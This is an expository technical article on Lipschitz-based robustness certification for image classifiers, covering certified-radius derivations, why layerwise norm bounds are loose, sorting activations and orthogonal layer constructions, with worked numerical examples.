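# Lipschitz-based robustness certification for ImageNet-scale and residual networks

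## From a bound on sensitivity to a guarantee about a prediction

Lipschitz-based certification is a method of proving that an image classifier's prediction will not change when someone alters the image slightly. The classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values and returns a score for each class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. In a neural network, a chain of layers computes these scores, each layer transforming the output of the one before it. The proof combines the top score's lead over the runner-up with an upper bound on how fast the scores can change as the pixels change. Together they give a distance within which no alteration can change the prediction. The calculation takes one forward pass, a single run of the network on the image. Until 2023, the method gave useful results only for small convolutional networks on small images. *Unlocking Deterministic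 Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) extended it to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extended it to networks with up to two billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

### Adversarial examples, attacks and proofs

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed why such proofs are needed. They took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change in the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found such a change for every image they tried. AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network of the time, classified every photograph in a randomly chosen set as "ostrich" after changes too faint to notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

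Random noise has a much weaker effect. On handwritten digits, about half the classifications were still correct under noise that made the digits hardly readable, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Tests with random noise are therefore a poor guide to the worst case. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), credits Biggio and colleagues with independently finding the same weakness in both neural networks and support vector machines, an older kind of classifier.

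A proof needs an exact definition of a "slight" change. Nearly all the work on Lipschitz certificates for images uses the l2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The images within l2 distance epsilon of an image x form a ball of radius epsilon around x. The most common radius is 36/255, about 0.141, which allows one pixel value to change by 36 of its 255 steps or many to change by smaller amounts. A classifier is robust at x, with radius epsilon, if it makes the same prediction for every image in that ball. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) observes that no useful classifier is robust at every x, since some inputs always lie next to a border between two classes. Researchers therefore count the test images at which a classifier is robust.

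An attack is a search for an adversarial example inside the ball. Finding one shows that the prediction is not robust, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is, because a better search might have succeeded. Defences that rested on failed attacks have a poor record. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) report that soon after ICLR 2018 announced its accepted papers, Athalye and colleagues found that many of the defences in them did not adequately protect networks. Adversarial training, which trains networks on attacked images, has held up better, but one can still only test the robustness of the networks it produces.

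A proof covers every point in the ball, including points that no existing attack would reach. Robustness is separate from the ease of proving it, and Brau and colleagues give an example of each without the other. A network trained with aggressive data augmentation may be hard to fool, with no way to prove it. A linear classifier has an exact formula for the distance from an input to its decision boundary, so proofs are trivial, but the distances may be tiny.

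### The Lipschitz constant

Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century German mathematician, asked when a differential equation has exactly one solution. His answer was a condition that now carries his name. A function f satisfies it if there is a number K such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

In words, the output never moves more than K times as far as the input. The smallest K for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant of f, and any number provably at least that large is a Lipschitz bound. For a smooth function with a single output, the constant is its steepest slope. So 3x has constant 3, and x² has none over the whole number line because it gets steeper without limit.

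The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer, the kind that makes up most of a network, is the spectral norm of its matrix. This is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector, and it equals the matrix's largest singular value. A matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 2. An orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects, preserves every length and so has spectral norm 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves this by writing the squared length of Wv as vᵀWᵀWv, which equals the squared length of v because WᵀW is the identity when W is orthogonal. The linear layers are separated by simple nonlinear functions called activations. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and has Lipschitz constant 1.

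The sensitivity bounds of successive layers multiply. If the first layer's output changes by at most K₁ times the change in its input, and the second's by at most K₂ times the change in its input, then the output of the pair changes by at most K₁K₂ times the change in the original input. Two layers with spectral norms 2 and 3 can therefore stretch a change by a factor of at most 6. Szegedy and colleagues used this rule in 2013 to bound AlexNet layer by layer. The product is always a valid bound, but it is often far above the true constant.

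### Deriving the certificate

Suppose a network has a Lipschitz bound K and predicts class y on an image x. The margin M is the score of y minus the score of its closest rival. Adding a perturbation δ to the image changes the score of y by a and the score of some rival class by b. The lead of y over that rival shrinks by b − a, so guaranteeing the prediction requires a limit on how large b − a can get.

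The Lipschitz condition limits the movement of all the scores taken together, and so it limits these two:

a² + b² ≤ K² · ‖δ‖²

Under that limit, b − a is largest when the two scores move equally far in opposite directions, the leader falling by K‖δ‖/√2 and the rival rising by the same amount. The lead then shrinks by √2 · K · ‖δ‖, and it can never shrink by more. Since the lead was at least M to begin with, y stays on top as long as √2 · K · ‖δ‖ is smaller than M. Rearranged, this says that no perturbation can change the prediction if its size is below

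M / (√2 · K)

which is the certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the rule in this form in 2018. With only two classes, a network can make do with a single score whose sign gives the answer. There is then only one number to move, and the radius is the size of the score divided by K, without the √2.

The √2 is a small improvement on the 2 that a more obvious argument gives. If we knew only that each score moves at most K times as far as the input, we would have to allow for the leading score falling by that full amount while its rival rises by the same amount, and the divisor would be 2K. Leino and colleagues start from this cruder bound and then tighten it. When K bounds the whole vector of scores, two scores cannot both change by the full amount.

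If a network with K = 1 gives an image's two highest-scoring classes scores of 0.60 and 0.35, the margin is 0.25, and dividing by √2 gives a certified radius of about 0.177. The prediction is therefore certified at 36/255 (0.141) but not at 72/255 (0.282), the next radius that papers commonly report. With K = 1, certification at these radii requires margins of about 0.20 and 0.40, respectively. If the best available bound were K = 2, the same scores would give a radius of only 0.088, which is too small for certification at either radius.

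A margin therefore has to be read together with K. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and K by ten, so the radius does not change. Brau and colleagues plot an example around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 at that image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most one had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

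K depends only on the network, so it has to be computed just once, after training. Each certificate then takes one subtraction and one division. Leino and colleagues certified a test set of 10,000 small images in under half a second.

### A separate bound for each rival

The formula above treats all rivals alike, as if any of them could close the gap at the same speed. The last layer of a classifier usually makes a finer calculation possible. That layer is linear: the score of class i is the product of a weight vector w_i with the output h(x) of the layers below, plus a constant. The lead of y over i is then (w_y − w_i) · h(x), again plus a constant, and its Lipschitz constant is at most

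K_yi = ‖w_y − w_i‖ · K_below

where K_below bounds all the layers before the last. The radius against class i is the lead over i divided by K_yi, and the certified radius is the smallest of these over all rivals. Tsuzuku and colleagues gave this version alongside the simpler one, and the later ImageNet work of Hu and colleagues relies on it. It is never worse than the simple formula with K taken as the product of K_below and the last layer's spectral norm, because ‖w_y − w_i‖ is at most √2 times that spectral norm.

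The gain is largest when two classes have similar weight vectors, as similar-looking classes may. Suppose K_below is 1, the scores are again 0.60 and 0.35, and the two weight vectors have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart. The distance between them is 1, so the radius against the runner-up is 0.25. The simple formula instead uses the spectral norm of the last layer, about 1.22 for these two vectors, and gives 0.144. Suppose there is also a third class with a score of 0.30 and a weight vector at right angles to both. Its distance from w_y is √2, so the lead of 0.30 over it gives a radius of 0.212. This is the certified radius, because it is smaller than the radius against the runner-up. The minimum must therefore be taken over every rival.

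### Clean accuracy, certified accuracy and what lies between

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at a radius epsilon is the share that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least epsilon. Papers also call this certified robust accuracy (CRA) or verified or verifiable robust accuracy (VRA). It never rises as epsilon grows and never exceeds clean accuracy.

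The definition has to include the word "correctly" because, as Brau and colleagues note, a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network labels a cat as a dog by a wide margin, the certified radius is large, and the certificate guarantees that the network will label every image within that radius a dog. Checking whether a prediction is correct requires the true label, which is available for a test set but not for a new image in use.

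A missing certificate also does not show that a prediction is fragile. K may be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant, and even the true constant is the steepest slope anywhere, which need not be near the image. Szegedy and colleagues noted that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not show that any exist. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on the share of images whose predictions are correct and robust, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit.

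Leino and colleagues report both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, using a standard attack that repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the network's error. Their network, trained to have a small Lipschitz bound, had a clean accuracy of 77.0%, an accuracy under attack of 69.2% and a certified accuracy of 58.4%. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between 58.4% and 69.2%, and about a ninth of the test images were neither certified nor misclassified under attack. An ordinarily trained network had a higher clean accuracy, 85.7%, but its accuracy under attack was 31.9%. Its certified accuracy was zero because its Lipschitz bound was too large to certify any image.

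### The four datasets

Nearly all the published results use four datasets of labelled images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 10,000 of them for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, with 600 images of the same size in each (*CIFAR 100*). Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels (galilai-group, *Tiny ImageNet*). The photographs in ImageNet vary in size, and researchers usually crop them to 224 by 224 pixels.

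| Dataset | Image size (pixels) | Numbers per image | Classes | Usual radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 100 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 200 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 (cropped) | 150,528 | 1,000 | 36/255, 1 |

The radii are the ones used in the LipNeXt experiments of Hu and colleagues. The radius of 1 on ImageNet comes from randomized smoothing, a competing method that certifies by a vote over many noisy copies of an image. The number of classes matters as much as the number of pixels, since the predicted class must outscore 9 others on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

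### Two tasks

The radius is a fraction, and Brau and colleagues divide the field's work accordingly into building networks whose Lipschitz constant is known and training them to produce large margins while still classifying well. A small, known constant is easy to get on its own. A network that returns the same scores for every image has a Lipschitz constant of zero but is useless as a classifier. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that such a network becomes the optimal solution if training demands an extremely large radius. Wide margins are also easy to get on their own, as in the ResNet-56 with a margin of 10.2.

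Local Lipschitz bounds, computed separately around each image, are tighter than one global bound for the whole input space but take more computation. Leino and colleagues proved that if local bounds certify a classifier's predictions on some finite set of points, then another classifier exists that makes the same predictions there and certifies all of them with a single global bound. The theorem does not provide a way to find that classifier, and they caution that training may not easily reach it.

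## Why the bound for a whole network is usually loose

The certified radius is the margin divided by √2 · K, where K is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, so a K that is ten times too large makes every radius ten times too small. Computing the exact constant is impractical for networks of a useful size, and the usual substitute, the product of the layers' spectral norms, can be a thousand times larger.

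### The exact constant

Each hidden unit in a ReLU network is either on, when it passes its value through, or off, when it outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the network multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. For two linear layers M₁ and M₂ with a ReLU between them, that matrix is M₂DM₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each unit that is on and 0 for each that is off. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of M₂DM₁ over all on-off patterns that some input produces. With 100 hidden units, there may be as many as 2¹⁰⁰ patterns.

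Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. A fast algorithm for it would therefore also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast algorithm. Their proof uses networks whose single output adds up the hidden units. The squared slope of such a network is a convex quadratic function of the units' on-off pattern, and maximising such a function over patterns is a standard NP-hard problem. Luo and colleagues credit Jordan and Dimakis with showing that no fast algorithm can give a good approximation in general either, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption that some of these problems take exponentially long to solve.

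These results concern the worst case, and the Lipschitz constant of a small network can still be computed exactly. Jordan and Dimakis did this with integer programming in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020). When they trained networks of increasing width on the same data, the exact constant rose only slightly, while the error of the faster estimators kept growing.

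### Multiplying the layers

The product of the layers' spectral norms bounds the Lipschitz constant without a search over activation patterns. Power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and its transpose, finds each norm with little computation. But the product equals the network's true Lipschitz constant only if a single change to the input is amplified by the full norm of every layer.

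The product of the layers' spectral norms can be much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, as two small matrices show. Suppose the first layer is diag(1, 0.1), which keeps the first coordinate and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the second layer is diag(0.1, 1), which does the opposite. Each has spectral norm 1, so the product bound is 1. Applying both layers shrinks each coordinate to a tenth, so the true constant is 0.1. Adding a ReLU between them changes neither the bound nor the true constant.

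Scaman and Virmaux explain the general case by how well the layers align. Each layer has one input direction that it stretches most, and it maps that direction to a particular output direction. The product bound is exact only if each activation turns one layer's output direction into the next layer's most-stretched input direction. ReLU can do little to align them because it only keeps or zeroes each coordinate. If the directions are random and the layers are wide, even the best on-off pattern preserves only about 1/π of the length along the next layer's most-stretched direction. For five layers with four activations between them, the product bound is then about 100 times too large, provided each layer stretches one direction far more than any other. In real layers the difference in stretching is less extreme, and the directions are not random after training.

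They also measured the gap on trained networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, which are small enough for a fine grid search to find the true constant almost exactly. SeqLip is their improved bound, which accounts for the alignment of neighbouring layers.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip bound | Constant from grid search | Product bound ÷ constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
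| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

From four to ten layers, the true constant grew less than threefold, while the product bound grew nearly 600-fold. SeqLip was tighter, but at ten layers it still overestimated the true constant by a factor of 144. For AlexNet, Scaman and Virmaux obtained a product bound of 36 million and a SeqLip estimate of 5.45 million, but could not tell how far either was from the true constant. With the product bound, a margin of 10 would give a certified radius about 20,000 times smaller than a one-step change in a single pixel value.

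In a network with many layers, modest errors in each layer's bound are enough to make the certified radius much too small. If each of 20 layers contributes a factor 10% too large, the bound for the whole network is too large by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. An image with a true radius of 0.177 would then get a certified radius of 0.026, far short of the usual 36/255 (0.141). Residual networks also add a layer's input back to its output, and the bound for that addition is another source of slack.

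### When the product is exact

The bound is loose for the two diagonal matrices because each has a strong direction and a weak one. An orthogonal matrix has no weak direction, since all its singular values equal 1. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so a stack of any depth has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The product of the matrices' norms is also 1, so the bound is exact.

A layer that outputs fewer values than it receives cannot preserve every length, and a classifier needs at least one such layer to reduce thousands of pixel values to a few class scores. The stack still has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 if the rows of these layers are orthonormal (of length 1 and at right angles to each other) and the width never increases from one layer to the next.

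A ReLU shortens a vector whenever it sets a nonzero entry to zero, so an orthogonal network with ReLUs may have a true Lipschitz constant below its bound of 1. The bound stays exact if the activation preserves length. Ordinary training steps destroy orthogonality, so these networks need special constructions to maintain it.

### Local and global bounds

The bounds above are global. Local bounds, which limit the slope only inside the ball around one image, can be much tighter, because many ReLU units stay on or stay off throughout a small ball, which leaves far fewer activation patterns to consider. Luo and colleagues describe several methods that use this, including Fast-Lip, which sorts the units into always on, always off and undecided before bounding the slope.

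Leino and colleagues measured how much product bounds could be tightened by comparing them with the steepest slopes an optimiser could find in one class's lead over another. The optimiser first searched the whole input space, then only the region within the certification radius of test images.

| Network | Product bound | Steepest slope found anywhere | Average steepest slope near a test image |
|---|---|---|---|
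| MNIST, ordinary training | 54,000 | 140 | 17.1 |
| MNIST, trained with the bound | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with the bound | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary training | 22,000,000 | 360 | 40.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, trained with the bound | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

On ordinary networks the global product bound is too loose to be useful. It is much tighter on networks that Leino and colleagues trained with the bound as part of the objective, because that training penalises any steepness that increases the bound. The gap between the bound and the steepest slope the optimiser found still widens with image size. Part of this may be because the search is harder in higher dimensions and the optimiser missed steeper slopes.

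Local bounds take much more time and memory than a global bound because each image needs its own calculation. Leino and colleagues compared their method with one by Lee and colleagues that trains and certifies with local bounds. On Tiny-ImageNet, the local method took 799 seconds per training epoch and used 715 megabytes per image, while Leino and colleagues' method took 40 seconds and used 10 megabytes.

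Leino and colleagues' theorem that a global bound can certify the same points as local bounds has a short proof. If local bounds certify two points at radius ε and the classifier gives them different labels, the points must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε of both and would need both labels. A new two-class classifier can then give every input the label of the nearest certified point. The sign of its score gives the class, and the size of the score is the distance to the nearest border between the classes, divided by ε. Moving an input changes this distance by at most the length of the move, so the score has a global Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ε. Every certified point is more than ε from the border, so its score is larger than 1 in size. Dividing that size by 1/ε gives a radius larger than ε, so the global bound certifies every point that the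 local bounds did.

The new classifier is a nearest-neighbour rule built from the same points it certifies. It shows that a global bound does not limit certified accuracy on a fixed, finite set of images, but not that a network trained on some images can do as well on others. The constructed classifier's Lipschitz constant also follows from geometry, whereas a trained network has to rely on the product of its layers' bounds.

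The experiments partly support this. With a global bound, Leino and colleagues certified 58.4% of CIFAR-10 test images and 22.4% of Tiny-ImageNet's at radius 36/255, compared with 51.3% and 20.1% for the local method. But their networks used MinMax, a sorting activation, while the local method used ReLU. When they trained their own networks with ReLU, the best results were 51.0% and 15.6%, about the same as the local method on CIFAR-10 and clearly worse on Tiny-ImageNet. Part of the global bound's advantage is therefore that it works with any activation whose Lipschitz constant is known, while the local method's analysis was specific to ReLU.

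A better global bound would have helped the CIFAR-10 network modestly. Replacing the product bound with the steepest slope found would have raised certified accuracy from 58% to 64%. The true Lipschitz constant cannot be smaller than a slope that actually occurs, so knowing it exactly would have given a certified accuracy of about 64% at most.

### Gradient attenuation

Besides a tight bound, a certificate needs a network that produces wide margins while keeping its Lipschitz constant small. The classifier in the proof above does this by changing its score at the maximum permitted rate almost everywhere. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) explains why many networks with a constraint on every layer cannot maintain that rate.

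The slope of a network's output at an input is the length of its gradient there. Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting at the output and multiplying by each layer's transposed matrix in turn. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, none of these steps can lengthen the gradient, so the network has slope 1 only if none of them shortens it. A ReLU deletes the components of the gradient that belong to units that are off, and no later step can restore the lost length. This loss is called gradient attenuation.

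The absolute value function |x| is a simple example of a loose bound. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. An unconstrained network can represent it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The hidden layer has weights 1 and −1 and the output layer has weights 1 and 1, so each layer has a spectral norm of √2. The product bound is therefore 2, twice the true constant. Dividing all the weights by √2 brings each norm down to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2.

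Adding layers does not solve the problem. Anil and colleagues proved that a network is linear if its weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1, its activations are elementwise, nondecreasing and 1-Lipschitz, and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. With ReLU activations, the gradient can keep length 1 only if every unit that affects the output stays on, and a ReLU that is always on passes its input through unchanged.

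In practice, training under a Lipschitz constraint involves a tradeoff between slope and nonlinearity. Anil and colleagues trained digit classifiers with the Lipschitz constant capped at 10. The steepest slope on the training data was about 8 with ReLU and much closer to 10 with their own activation. Tightening the constraint on ReLU networks also left more units on most of the time. In the worst case, about 10% were on for every image and so contributed no nonlinearity.

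### Sorting activations

Their remedy was GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves their norm, and backpropagation likewise just reorders the gradient. GroupSort is nonlinear because the order depends on the input. The theorem about linear networks does not apply to it because it does not treat each unit separately. With groups of two, it replaces a pair (a, b) with the larger and the smaller value. Anil and colleagues call this version MaxMin, others call it MinMax, and Chernodub and Nowicki had proposed it in 2016 under another name.

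MinMax recovers the absolute value exactly. The hidden values in the constrained network above are x/√2 and −x/√2. MinMax sorts them into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and an output layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 turns these into |x|. Both layers have norm 1, and the slope of the output is still 1 in absolute value.

Anil and colleagues also proved that if a network with constrained layers has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, every weight matrix can be replaced with one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. Requiring orthogonal layers therefore does not rule out any of these functions. Combining orthogonal layers with sorting activations also keeps the product bound exact.

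Anil and colleagues compared activations on a task where the best possible 1-Lipschitz function is a cone that scores exactly 1. With 128 inputs and three layers, ReLU networks scored 0.51 and MinMax networks 0.87. With 512 inputs the scores fell to 0.46 and 0.72, and at seven layers they were 0.49 and 0.88. Sorting the whole layer at once scored 1.00 in every case, although they found it often harder to train than MinMax.

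The gain carries over to certification. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Leino and colleagues, replacing ReLU with MinMax raised certified accuracy from 51.0% to 58.4% and clean accuracy from 67.9% to 77.0%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the MinMax network certified more images than the ReLU network even though its bound was larger (12.5 against 7.7), so its margins must have been wide enough to more than offset the larger bound. MinMax roughly doubled training time on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on Tiny-ImageNet.

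### What the approximation theorem covers

Anil and colleagues then proved that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function that has a single output and takes its inputs from a closed and bounded set. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) restates this result in terms of the uniform norm, meaning that for any tolerance, some network stays within that tolerance of the function at every point of the set.

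The theorem allows l2 distances between inputs, but it does not constrain the layers by their spectral norms. After the first layer, it instead limits the sum of the absolute values in each row of a weight matrix to 1. The proof needs this limit because it combines two networks f and g into a third that computes the larger of f and g, by running them side by side and sorting their outputs. This stacks their first weight matrices on top of each other, which leaves every row sum unchanged but can increase the spectral norm. For example, stacking two identity matrices, each of norm 1, gives a matrix of norm √2. Anil and colleagues left open whether networks with spectral-norm constraints, which l2 certification normally uses, can also approximate every function the theorem covers. In experiments, they had not found one that such networks could not approximate.

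The theorem also does not limit how deep the approximating network must be. Cohen, Huster and Cohen point out in *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) that ordinary networks need only two layers to approximate any continuous function, while nobody had shown that any fixed depth suffices under a Lipschitz constraint. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the approximating network either.

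Later work filled part of the gap with residual networks. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output, even with ReLU activations. This is consistent with the result about linear networks because adding a layer's input back to its output lets the gradient bypass the ReLU. For instance, x − 2 · ReLU(x) equals −|x|, which has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The paper also proves a version with GroupSort whose layers need to be only three units wider than the input.

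Less has been proven for classifiers with more than two classes, which have several outputs. Anil and colleagues extended their theorem to several outputs only for the case where input and output distances are both measured by the largest change in any one coordinate. Brau and colleagues report that the general case is still open, so no theorem yet guarantees that a 1-Lipschitz network can approximate the best possible 1-Lipschitz scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes under the l2 norm.

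## Layers with a known Lipschitz constant, and the small networks built from them

The product of the layers' norms is a tight bound when every layer preserves length, but ordinary training does not produce such layers. Up to 2022, researchers controlled the layers either by adding a penalty to the training loss or by computing the weights with a formula that keeps the norm at 1 or below.

### Penalties and power iteration

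A penalty on a layer's spectral norm needs an estimate of that norm at every training step. Power iteration supplies one cheaply. It starts with any vector u and repeats two steps:

v = Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖, then u = Wv / ‖Wv‖

The current estimate of the norm is ‖Wv‖. Each round strengthens the part of v along the direction W stretches most, so v turns towards that direction. For the matrix diag(2, 1), which has norm 2, and the starting vector (1, 1)/√2, the first three estimates are 1.84, 1.99 and 1.999.

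The *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* (2024) describes keeping u from the previous training step and running a single round, since the weights change only slightly between steps. The method also works for convolutions, because multiplying by the transposed matrix is itself a convolution, with the channels swapped and the kernel flipped.

The estimate approaches the norm from below, since v has length 1 and W cannot stretch it by more than the norm. A small underestimate does little harm during training, but in a certificate it would make K too small and the radius too large, so the estimate needs many more rounds once the weights are final.

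Researchers have penalised different things. Brau and colleagues trace the approach to the Parseval networks of Cisse and colleagues, whose penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. That sum is zero only when W is orthogonal. With the right step size, one gradient step on this penalty replaces W with

W(I + ½(I − WᵀW))

which is also one step of the Björck–Bowie algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69 after one step, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. But the classification loss pulls the weights away again at every update, and training can afford only a few of these steps each time. The layers end up close to orthogonal, with no guarantee that their constant is 1.

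Leino and colleagues' GloRo method includes the whole network's Lipschitz bound in the loss and does not require any layer to have norm 1. Hu and colleagues chose it for their ImageNet work because it added the least running time and memory of the leading methods. Its weakness is that limiting a layer's largest singular value does not keep the others from being small, so the layer may still shrink its input in most directions.

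### Formulas that keep the norm at 1

The alternative is to train a free matrix θ and have the layer use W = Φ(θ), where Φ returns a matrix of norm at most 1 for every θ. Gradient descent can then run unchanged. Every training step has to compute Φ and backpropagate through it, but after training, W can usually be computed once and stored.

The simplest map, which Miyato and colleagues proposed, divides θ by its spectral norm. This sets the largest singular value to 1 and leaves the others below it, so gradients still shrink. Most later maps produce orthogonal matrices instead.

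Skew Orthogonal Convolution (SOC), by Singla and Feizi, uses the matrix exponential. It forms A = θ − θᵀ, which changes sign when transposed, and computes

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal. If A has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), then exp(A) rotates the plane by one radian, about 57 degrees. A program can compute only finitely many terms of the series. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual choice is five terms in training and twelve afterwards. In the rotation example, stopping at A⁵ gives a matrix that stretches every vector by a factor of 1.0009, above the limit of 1. Stopping at A¹² brings the error below one part in a billion.

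Cayley layers, by Trockman and Kolter, start from the same A and compute

(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

For the A above, the result is a quarter turn. The layer doesn't need to truncate a series, but it has to invert a matrix with as many rows as the layer has channels.

Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT), by Xu and colleagues, takes a free matrix V and computes

V(VᵀV)^(−1/2)

This sets every singular value of V to 1 and leaves its singular vectors unchanged, which gives the orthogonal matrix closest to V. The inverse square root takes the most computation, and LOT approximates it with ten rounds of Newton's method, each consisting of several matrix multiplications.

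Cholesky layers factor θᵀθ into LLᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal, and return θ(Lᵀ)⁻¹. For the single column (3, 4), θᵀθ is 25, L is 5 and the result is (0.6, 0.8). With several columns, the method also removes from each column, in order, the part that overlaps with earlier ones. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software library of such layers, notes that the amount of computation grows with the cube of the matrix size but that standard numerical libraries do it very efficiently.

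Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, gave up exact orthogonality for speed. Their AOL layer only rescales the columns of a free matrix P. It divides column i by

√( Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ )

where the sum adds up the absolute inner products of column i with every column, including itself. Take P with columns (1, 0) and (1, 1). The sums are 2 and 3, so the divisors are √2 and √3, and the rescaled matrix has singular values 1 and 0.41. The norm is within the limit, but one direction shrinks by more than half. If the columns are already at right angles, the rescaling merely gives each of them length 1, and the result is exactly orthogonal. Prach and Lampert report that training moves the weights close to that case.

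The block reflector layer (BRO) comes from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. It computes

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

from a free matrix V that has fewer columns than rows. For the single column V = (1, 1), VᵀV is 2 and VVᵀ is the 2 × 2 matrix of ones. The 2s cancel, and W is the identity minus the matrix of ones, with rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0). It maps (3, 1) to (−1, −3), which has the same length. The vector (1, 1) itself turns into (−1, −1), while (1, −1), at right angles to it, does not move. W is therefore a reflection that flips the directions in V and keeps the rest.

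This also explains why V has to be narrow. If V is square and has full rank, its columns span the whole space, so W is −I regardless of V's entries and the layer cannot learn anything. A narrow V also reduces computation, since the matrix to invert has only as many rows as V has columns. However, a single BRO layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, because W is always symmetric. A quarter turn, for example, is not symmetric, although two reflections in a row can produce one.

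Several other constructions, among them CPL and SLL, build an activation and a residual connection into the layer.

### Why an orthogonal kernel does not make an orthogonal convolution

These formulas apply directly to fully connected layers, where the weight matrix is the whole linear map. A convolutional layer instead slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an input with several numbers (channels) at each position. Its Lipschitz constant is the norm of the full matrix that represents this operation. With 64 input and 64 output channels, a 3 × 3 kernel has 36,864 weights, but for a 32 × 32 input the full matrix is 65,536 × 65,536.

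Reshaping the kernel into a 64 × 576 matrix and orthogonalizing that matrix does not make the convolution orthogonal, because neighbouring windows overlap. For example, the single-channel kernel (1, 1)/√2 has length 1. Sliding it along the constant signal (1, 1, 1, 1), wrapping around at the end, gives √2 at every position. The signal's length grows from 2 to 2√2, a factor of √2, which is the norm of the convolution. The same kernel maps the alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1) to zero.

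With a 3 × 3 kernel, each pixel falls into nine windows, and the stretch can reach a factor of 3. Dividing the kernel by 3 restores the bound but shrinks many inputs far more than necessary. If the window moves by its own width each time, the windows don't overlap. In the example, (1, 1, 1, 1) then becomes (√2, √2), which still has length 2. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, proved that in this case orthogonalizing the reshaped kernel is enough to make the convolution orthogonal.

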